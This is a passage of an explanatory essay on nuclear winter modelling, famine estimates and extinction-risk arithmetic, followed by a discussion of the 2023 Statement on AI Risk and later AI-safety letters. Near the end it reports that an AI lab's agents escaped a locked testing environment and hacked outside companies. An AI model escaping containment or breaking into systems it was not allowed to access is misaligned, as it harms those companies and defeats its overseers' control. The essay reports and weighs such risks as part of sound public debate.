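Livermore's two cases happen to match the two camps' views of the target. With a low fuel load like Atlanta's, the Livermore team got the same result as Los Alamos. With the fuel load that the Toon–Robock group expects in South Asian cities, it got something like that group's result, but for a shorter time. The most useful thing to measure therefore seems to be the quantity of burnable material in those cities. That measurement would not fully settle the dispute, because the Livermore team had to specify how much fuel burned, and the Los Alamos team doubts that so much would burn under rubble. The Livermore team also reported large uncertainty in the cooling, which depends on what the smoke contains.

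In a seminar in late 2019, Reisner said his recent simulations had produced no firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton weapon. He also estimated that attacks would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. One hundred bombs on separate cities would meet that condition, so he was not ruling out the effect in principle.

### Bigger wars and other climate models

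India and Pakistan could now fight a larger war than the 100-bomb one. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) considered a war in which India attacks cities with 100 weapons and Pakistan with 150, some of them considerably more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that it would kill 50 to 125 million people and produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot, which would reduce sunlight at the surface by 20% to 35%, cool the world by 2 to 5°C, and cut precipitation by 15% to 30%.

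"Rapidly Expanding Nuclear Arsenals in Pakistan and India Portend Regional and Global Catastrophe" projected that the two countries would have 400 to 500 weapons by 2025. SIPRI's count for January 2026 is 360, so the war it models would use about 70% of the combined arsenal, more than the half that the National Academies committee considers likely. The paper's upper estimate of 125 million deaths is about 1.5% of the world's population. Whether an India–Pakistan war could become a global catastrophe therefore depends on how much the soot would cool the climate and how many crops would fail as a result.

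*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effects of putting 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere and found that average surface temperatures fell by more than 8°C. Because the simulation started with that amount of soot, it does not help decide whether a war would produce it.

Climate models agree better than fire models, but they differ on how long soot stays in the atmosphere. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) put 12 to 24 Tg of soot into a Canadian model that nobody had used for nuclear war. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year. The rest had an e-folding time of about three and a half years, well under half the figure Mills and colleagues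 found.

The cooling was not proportional to the soot either. Averaged over years 6 to 15, it was 0.6°C with 24 Tg and 0.2°C with 12 Tg. With the larger amount, a greater share of the soot rose high enough to last. With 12 Tg, the surface even warmed by about 0.4°C in the first summer, partly because the hot, sooty air above sent heat back down. The study is a preprint, and its model represents the stratosphere coarsely, so other groups need to check whether the warming is real. These researchers cite an estimate that the Australian wildfires of 2019 put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5% was soot. The 5 Tg in the India–Pakistan scenario is over 200 times as much soot.

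In 2026 a British team simulated a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, that temperatures fell by around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and that the effects lasted about six years. The team also tracked radioactive material attached to the soot. In the simulation, about 40% of the long-lived material landed in the Southern Hemisphere. Fallout could therefore reach countries far from a war, though the amount would again depend on how much soot rises high enough to travel.

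### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academies committee first used classified information to examine how modellers estimate emissions from nuclear fires. In a second, public phase, it reviewed the whole chain of effects from explosion to social collapse. All four of the committee's scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, and the closest to an India–Pakistan war is an exchange of 150 warheads.

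The committee was most confident about climate simulation, which it described as relatively robust. It was much less confident about most other steps in the causal chain, including how cities would burn and how ecosystems would respond. This is consistent with the similar results that Los Alamos and Mills and colleagues got when they used the same climate model and the same soot input.

The committee found that existing models of nuclear blast and heat rely on limited test data and simplified physics, and it asked for three-dimensional models that account for real streets and hills. It also wanted military experts to draw up scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The amount of soot depends heavily on this mix, because a warhead that hits a missile silo in open country burns far less than one that hits a city.

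The committee warned that the cities burned in the 1940s may be poor guides to how modern cities would burn, since building materials and fire standards have changed. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that later starts a larger fire. Nobody knows how much firefighters could do. The ratio of black soot to other carbon particles in the smoke is also highly uncertain, and it affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises.

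Models of smoke plumes can simulate a rising column, but they require the size and heat of the fire beneath it as inputs, and for cities these are guesses. The committee told researchers to try a range of smoke heights, amounts and compositions instead of assuming a single starting height, which is a criticism of the method Mills and colleagues used. It also called for models that include moisture, clouds and rain, and that criticism applies equally to Los Alamos.

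Even the climate work has gaps. Predictions for the oceans rely on one Earth system model, and earlier ozone studies did not treat organic particles properly. Biologists have many studies of gradual warming, but they cannot simply reverse the results to predict the effects of sudden cooling, because plants, animals and people would have almost no time to adapt.

The committee mainly recommended a series of model intercomparison projects, which climate scientists already use to study global warming. In these projects, several teams run different models with identical inputs, and the spread in their results shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the models. Fire modellers would pass a low and a high estimate to plume modellers, who would do the same for climate modellers, and so on to the people who study crops and trade. Each group could then study its own step without carrying over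 every earlier disagreement. In the India–Pakistan dispute, both sides would model the same city, weather and fuel, which they have never done.

The committee did not say which camp was right. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at a webinar on the study that only the larger scenarios would likely put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that the smaller ones were "context dependent". Either camp could therefore still be right about a war of 100 or 150 weapons.

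### The two camps and the UN panel

Ross, who sides with the university scientists, thinks institutions explain much of the disagreement. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories have an interest in the doubt, because weapons designed for a first strike would lose much of their purpose if soot from a successful strike ruined the attacker's own harvests, which the university scientists call "self-assured destruction". Ross complains that the laboratories have far more money than the universities but do not work with them, and that laboratory staff call the other side "the nuclear winter community".

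The Los Alamos scientists believe their work supplies physics that the earlier studies lacked. In their reply, they argued that discussing the plausibility of nuclear winter is premature without detailed fire research of the kind they had begun. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject affects national security and that scientists should be "very even handed" about it. Ross interprets this as a preference for moderate estimates regardless of the evidence. Dubey's words could also simply mean that nobody should favor either side.

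Livermore's findings are a problem for Ross's account, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and still found cooling when it assumed enough fuel. Knowing who employs a scientist also doesn't help estimate how much there is to burn in Lahore. Ross grants that neither side was politically neutral and that the uncertainties are real.

Hess argues that policymakers should assume the worst until researchers resolve the question, because millions of lives are at stake. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to avoid a war, but it works poorly for comparing nuclear war with another danger, because assuming the worst about only one of them decides the comparison in advance.

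In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Its study is the UN's first on the environmental effects since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained. The panel is to examine physical effects and social consequences at local, regional and planetary scale, so it can cover the fallout that the National Academies had to leave out. Ross, writing in October 2025, expected the panel's report in 2027.

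## Famine after a nuclear war, and whether anyone would survive

If a nuclear war cools the planet, hunger could kill many more people than the bombs. The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Xia and her co-authors wrote that more than five billion people "could" die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, but Rutgers wrote in its press release, *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, that they "would".

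### From soot to hunger

Xia's group assumed six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, rather than simulating fires, and calculated what each would do to the food supply. They used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then fed those changes into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They used a third model to estimate the catch of wild sea fish.

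Average cooling over farmland peaked at between 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and 14.8°C with 150 Tg. Calories from the four crops fell by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg, by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Even a 7% drop would be the largest since United Nations records began in 1961. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

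Getting from harvests to a number of hungry people took further assumptions. The group applied the average loss in the four crops to every other crop. They assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat everything in storage during the first year. In the version behind the headline figures, half the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people, and the other half still goes to animals. Each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to stay alive and work, and gives everyone else nothing. For each country that runs short:

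*people without food = population − (calories available per day ÷ 1,911)*

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons fired at urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
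| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used figures for 2010. The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes the war reported as "US–Russian", which also includes attacks on China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. On these numbers, famine passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe between 5 and 16 Tg.

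A nuclear war could cause worse food shortages in countries that did not fight than in those that did. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 47 million tonnes of soot, India would lose about 18% of its food, while China would lose 82% and the United States 79%. Cooling does more damage to crops at higher latitudes because temperatures there are already closer to the minimum the crops need.

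### Trade, animal feed and sharing

The smallest figure in the table, 255 million people without food in the 5 Tg case, is due more to the loss of trade than to soot. By the same method, ending trade in 2010 with no war would have left about 5% of the world's population, or roughly 350 million people, without food. The 5 Tg figure is lower only because people in that case eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. The world would then have 13.5% more food for people than it did in 2010, but without trade much of it would not reach the countries that need it.

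Xia's group also calculated what would happen if everyone shared food equally. There would be enough for all with 5 Tg, and with 16 Tg if households halved their waste. Even with 47 Tg, nobody would need to starve if people ate all the crops grown for animals and wasted nothing. So the 2.5 billion people in that row would go hungry because countries fail to share. With 150 Tg, even equal sharing and the same measures would provide only about 1,080 kilocalories per person a day, less than a body uses at rest.

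Equal sharing seems unlikely. More than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though farmers grew more than enough food for everyone. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own consumers, though that shortage was tiny compared with the one expected after a nuclear war.

Redirecting animal feed to people helps most in the intermediate cases. With 16 Tg of soot, the United States would lose 46% of its food if farmers kept feeding their animals, but less than 1% if half of that feed grain went to people. With 150 Tg, it would lose about 99% either way, because there would be hardly any grain to redirect.

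Other choices also raise the estimated death toll. The group left out hardier crops, greenhouses, emergency foods and any movement of farming to warmer regions. They also did not subtract the people killed by the bombs from the number who would need food.

Some modelling choices lower the death count. The models omit killing frosts, radioactive contamination, extra ultraviolet light, and the loss of fuel, fertiliser and machinery. The count assumes that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which few governments would manage. It also stops after two years, before the worst harvests in the 150 Tg case.

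For a war in South Asia, the study probably overstates the famine, because most of the world's factories, ports and governments would still be working. For the largest war, its omissions could easily make it understate the famine, because the countries that make much of the world's fertiliser and farm machinery would be in ruins.

### What the soot dispute does to the toll

The amount of soot matters more than any of these corrections. If the Los Alamos team is right that 100 small bombs would produce no more than about 2 Tg of soot, an India–Pakistan war of that size would cause little or no famine through its effect on the climate, although panic in the food markets could still cause some.

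Another weakness of the 150 Tg case is that it requires 4,400 warheads on urban targets, more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed. The National Academies' scenario for a US–Russian war has 400 warheads exploding in or near urban areas. If soot scaled in proportion to warheads, this war would produce about 14 Tg, close to the second row of the table. That estimate is crude, because the first warheads would probably hit the places with the most to burn. But it suggests that the figure of five billion applies to a war in which nearly every available weapon is aimed at cities, and that a war fought mainly against military forces might put fewer than a billion people at risk.

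### Crop studies since 2025

Newer work mostly tests the crop models. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found that annual maize production would fall by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and take 7 to 12 years to recover. According to PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable*, they chose maize to represent the expected fate of agriculture as a whole. Their results are close to those of the 2022 study, but Xia and one of her climate modellers worked on both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had done the studies.

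Shi and colleagues also found that damage from ultraviolet light would peak six to eight years after the war, just as harvests were recovering. The soot destroys ozone but also blocks sunlight, so more ultraviolet reaches the ground only as the soot clears. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), the harm to health would be smaller than the early deaths from explosions and hunger, and few researchers have studied how the radiation would affect ecosystems in a colder climate.

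McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, modelled traditional local varieties of barley, maize, rice and sorghum and found many of them poorly suited to the new climate. Farmers have bred these varieties to cope with harsh local conditions, but that gives them no particular advantage once those conditions change. Farmers would need seed from somewhere colder, and it would have to reach them in time.

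Until recently nobody had grown staple crops in the light and temperatures of a simulated nuclear winter. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew wheat, canola and potatoes under these conditions in growth chambers (*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, 2026). In the chamber simulating an extreme nuclear winter in the tropics, at 18 to 20°C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the global average. The canola and potatoes also did well, though there was only one pot of each.

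In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The team recovered between 0.6 and 2.8 tonnes of grain per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would get much less from a flattened field. Wheat in brighter light stayed upright, which suggests that the dim light caused the collapse. Canola stayed upright even in the dim chamber. Crop models do not include stem collapse, so they may overestimate temperate harvests. The experiment used only a handful of pots and is reported in a preprint, but it is the first direct check on calculations otherwise based on crops grown in ordinary sunshine.

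### Emergency foods

Some researchers think that people could prevent much of the famine. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* uses an optimisation model to look for the best response to 150 Tg of soot. That response combines continued trade with rapid changes in what people grow and eat, and with enough cooperation it might prevent most of the deaths, perhaps all. The foods considered include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

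*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates what it would take to feed the whole United States without farming, using edible microbes and chemically synthesised food. The factories would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of the country's annual output. Running them would use about 16% of US natural gas production and 6% of its electricity. At that rate, the country's gas reserves could feed the present population for more than five centuries.

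The difficulty is feeding people until the factories open. The world stores roughly nine months' supply of food, though this varies with the harvests. Richards warns that if disaster came when stocks were low, people might run out before the new food arrived. He recommends building pilot plants beforehand and keeping larger stocks. The figures also depend on America having working gas fields and power stations, which it probably would not have after a war with Russia, so they fit a distant war or a volcanic eruption better.

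*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* presents balanced diets made from emergency foods. It lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties, along with the possibility that governments would make things worse. An optimisation model finds the best plan available, but carrying it out after a nuclear war would require ships, fuel and the consent of countries with food to spare.

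### Survivors in the south

Even in the worst case in the table, about 1.4 billion people would still have food after two years. In the 150 Tg case, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year would be 24% higher than normal, because the cooler weather suits its wheat. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Xia's group expected both countries to receive refugees from hungrier places.

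*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on frost-resistant crops if all trade stopped, even with Australia. It excludes the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, since those would run out. Fuel and medicines might be a bigger problem than calories, because New Zealand imports most of both. Losing them would make life much harder and shorter but would not kill everyone.

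In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. No published famine estimate comes close to that, but it is hard to say how small the remaining chance of extinction is.

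### Six in a trillion

In 2024 one analyst put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, for a typical year between 2025 and 2050. The calculation starts with a 1.31% annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war. If that happens, there is a 4.22% chance that the world cannot grow enough food, even with equal sharing, no waste and all edible animal feed going to people. By the analyst's reckoning, that would take at least 84 Tg of soot. The last step is a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage kills everyone:

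0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The analyst then combined this with a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which came from the pattern of deaths in past wars. The combined estimate is the geometric mean, the square root of the product:

√(5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹²

An ordinary average would be 47 times higher, and is the better choice for someone who trusts both estimates equally. The lower estimate is also based largely on wars fought before any weapon could darken the sky.

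The one-in-a-million step is the weakest. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its average chance of dying out in a given year is about one in a million. Critics objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, while the calculation needs the risk in a year without enough food. The analyst replied that humans are so much safer than other mammals that it would take a famine to raise their risk to the mammal average. That could be true, but the data don't show it. Luke Oman, one of the scientists behind the 2007 climate study, guessed that 150 Tg of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Using 1 in 10,000 for the last step raises the product to about 1 in 18 million per year.

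A broader objection is that the model itself may be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the calculation has missed something and that the true annual risk is 1 in 100,000. The overall annual risk is then at least 1 in a million, even if the risk is zero in the other 90% of cases. That is about 170,000 times the published figure of 6 in a trillion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some banks used models that gave absurdly low odds to losses that soon happened. The analyst answered that the war statistics came from 111 different models, and that unknown factors might just as well make the risk lower. But a risk as small as 6 in a trillion can rise far more than it can fall, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out.

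None of this makes extinction likely. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, which counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, were far higher than the analyst's but still below 1% by 2100. But the objections undermine any comparison that relies on the analyst's tiny estimate for nuclear war. The same analyst guessed that AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year, about 1.7 million times the estimate for nuclear war. If the annual nuclear risk were 1 in a million, AI would be only ten times as likely to cause extinction.

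### Collapse without extinction

Many philosophers worry about existential risk, which ÓhÉigeartaigh, following Nick Bostrom, defines as the risk of either extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if millions of people survived it. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, so governments might then fail to contain a pandemic that they could contain today.

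Critics of the 6-in-a-trillion estimate raise more specific dangers. A government losing an all-out war might release secret biological weapons. A war that wrecked both Russia and the NATO countries could leave an authoritarian state dominant just as advanced AI arrived, and that state might hold power permanently. These critics mostly agree that the soot alone would not kill everyone.

The analyst considers full recovery from a collapse extremely likely, and complains that people turn to vaguer dangers whenever closer study makes a well-understood one look smaller. The complaint has some merit, since nobody has a worked-out estimate of how likely a permanent dictatorship would be after a nuclear war. But the evidence for recovery isn't good either. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Their descendants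 are alive today, but outsiders took most of the land while the survivors were weak. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no outsiders to conquer the survivors or help them.

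## The 2023 statement that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 AI researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence warning titled *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote the statement and confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

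### Who signed, and why it was so short

The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and were then the two most cited computer scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Some signatories knew more about nuclear weapons than about AI. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock is one of the climate scientists who predict severe cooling after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

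Two months earlier, as Goudarzi (2023) reported for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed a much more specific letter. They asked AI laboratories to pause training for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. People who shared their fears but thought a six-month pause was pointless had a good reason not to sign.

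Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the statement was kept brief to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that he also called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

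In a preamble, the organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who thinks she is almost alone in worrying about extinction may keep quiet to protect her reputation, and hundreds of her colleagues may be doing the same. A public list of names gives them less reason to stay quiet. A longer list works better, so it made sense to choose wording that many people could accept.

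### What "alongside" commits a signatory to

The signatories compare how much priority the world should give to reducing certain risks, without claiming that the risks are equally large or likely. Priority also depends on how much further work would help, which the statement does not specify.

The word "extinction" applies only to AI. Pandemics and nuclear war appear as "societal-scale risks", a phrase that covers disasters most people would survive. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this century, and that nuclear war has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 800 million. Each risk then has eight million expected deaths, so this person could reasonably give them the same priority while believing that nuclear catastrophe is more likely and would kill fewer people.

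Robock's signature need not imply that he considers the two risks equal. In 2016 he told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, that nuclear weapons were "the greatest threat that humans pose to humanity", according to its *X-risk News of the Week*. He may have changed his mind by 2023, but he could have signed the statement while still holding that view.

The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) lists several mechanisms from an email Hendrycks sent to CBS, including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics and a growing dependence on AI that could make it hard to switch systems off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave a fuller account in June. The other signatories had not endorsed either list, and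 the statement was kept short so that they wouldn't have to.

The headline of the organisers' press release went further than their one-sentence statement. It put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk. In the New York Times, Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported a warning that people should consider AI a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The Decoder's *Existential risk* was closer to the statement, describing a call to take extreme AI risks as seriously as nuclear war.

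Hendrycks also used nuclear history to argue that the problem was manageable. In the press release, he said the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. The precedent looks weaker now than in 2023 because New START has since expired without a replacement.

### Objections and replies

The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed the statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines, he decided that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction"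 and less to the comparison.

The word "extinction" was in the statement when he signed it. He reasonably took "alongside" to mean that the risks are alike, but the sentence does not say that, and he overlooked its explicit mention of extinction risk. His case is a good reason not to treat the list of signatories as a count of people who expect AI to kill everyone. It is hard to know how many others read the sentence as he did.

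In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) accepted that future AI might be dangerous but disputed that the risk was urgent. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. At the time, COVID-19 was still spreading and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories instead thought the danger depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, as Lazar and his colleagues suspected most did, then AI's existing harms should come first.

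This leaves out a middle position. A signatory might think that dangerous systems could arrive in five or fifteen years and that effective safeguards would take just as long to build, which would make the work urgent even though the danger was not immediate. Hendrycks made a similar point when he said that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. A company leader might also believe the danger was close and still keep the data centres running on the grounds that a rival would carry on anyway, which is coherent reasoning but also very convenient for the company.

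Events since 2023 have weakened the claim that the danger was a long way off. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Nobody died, and a break-in is far less serious than extinction, but the developers had lost control of existing systems, without any unforeseeable breakthrough. Narayanan still holds the calmer view of AI that he and Sayash Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

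Lazar and colleagues also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as worsening inequality and the loss of individual freedom. They thought that a "rogue human" using AI would be a threat much sooner than a rogue AI system. The 2023 statement does not exclude attacks by such people, since "extinction from AI" could include an engineered pandemic, but most readers would not picture them.

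In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the organisers replied that different risks often have the same remedies. They supported a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's social effects, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability would cover both copyright infringement and help with making chemical weapons. It would do less to prevent extinction, because no lawsuit could follow and a company willing to risk its own staff's lives may not worry much about damages. The organisers also supported AI Now's proposal to require that people can override an AI system's decisions, which seems more useful against both kinds of harm. Lazar and colleagues did not offer evidence that fear of extinction takes attention from other problems.

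Critics also charged that the warning served the companies that signed it. They argued that rules designed for hypothetical rogue systems might strengthen the leading firms, whose executives wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

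Executives gave up almost nothing by signing, so the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are weak evidence of what they believed. But it is harder to suspect Kane or Robock of commercial self-interest, since they had no AI products to sell. The statement also proposed no rule that could favour one company over another. The charge of self-interest is stronger against the regulations that company leaders called for elsewhere, and people can judge those on their merits.

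### Is AI more like nuclear winter?

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to recent attempts to equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack, which they said relied on an analogy from the early Cold War. They preferred to compare AI with the "uncertain and complex cascades of a nuclear winter". Their examples were already happening: AI-powered disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and fake images and recordings weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

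They feared a return of the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race. This could happen with AI if governments expect a single moment to decide everything, because they would then have a strong reason to reach it first and little reason to repair smaller damage before then.

The comparison with nuclear winter works well in one respect. In the famine studies, the death toll depends heavily on whether governments share food after the harvest fails. If AI had eroded a country's ability to agree on basic facts, that country would probably handle such a shortage worse. AI could therefore add to the deaths from some other disaster without killing anyone directly.

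The comparison is poor in other respects. Nuclear winter has a definite beginning, and leaders can prevent all of it by not burning cities, but disinformation has no equivalent moment. According to The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025), nuclear winter would destroy civilisation within months or years, while climate change unfolds over decades and leaves time to adapt. The claim about civilisation goes beyond the famine studies, but the contrast in timing is sound, and a gradual loss of trust looks more like climate change. Soot also eventually falls out of the sky, whereas people can keep copying software as long as they have computers.

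The larger problem is that calling Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples a nuclear winter makes them sound as deadly as one, without explaining how they would kill so many people. Modellers of nuclear winter disagree about the quantities, but each step from soot to hunger has a known mechanism. The examples lead to polarised and mistrustful societies, and it would take several further steps to get from there to the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

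Their criticism also applies better to the press release than to the statement itself. The signatories did not predict a sudden catastrophe. Pandemics, the other example they chose, spread over months, and "nuclear war" naturally includes the famine that might follow.

### The demands of 2025 and 2026

Later statements made more specific demands. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, as did Prince Harry, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Mike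 Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer. The number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both statements, said the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never reached a consensus. Still, Russell is right that developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it.

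The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the existing lack of regulation. The remainder could include people who were undecided or wanted only mild rules, so the 64% is a better measure of support for the proposal.

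On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

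The signatories wanted the means to slow development in case the world needed them, but were not yet asking anyone to slow down. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development. In 2023, too, signatories had agreed on a carefully limited request and then seen it reported as a bolder one.

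We can't infer what most insiders think from the signatures of more than 1,000 of them. According to a count quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Some employees who did not sign may not have seen the letter.

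Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. The analogy is fair about the size of the risk, but a bridge usually has an owner who can close it, while no one can stop AI development in every country. That is why the signatories first asked for the tools to do so. Zvi, who supports the letter, agrees that it understates the danger and thinks it was deliberately vague to win more signatures.

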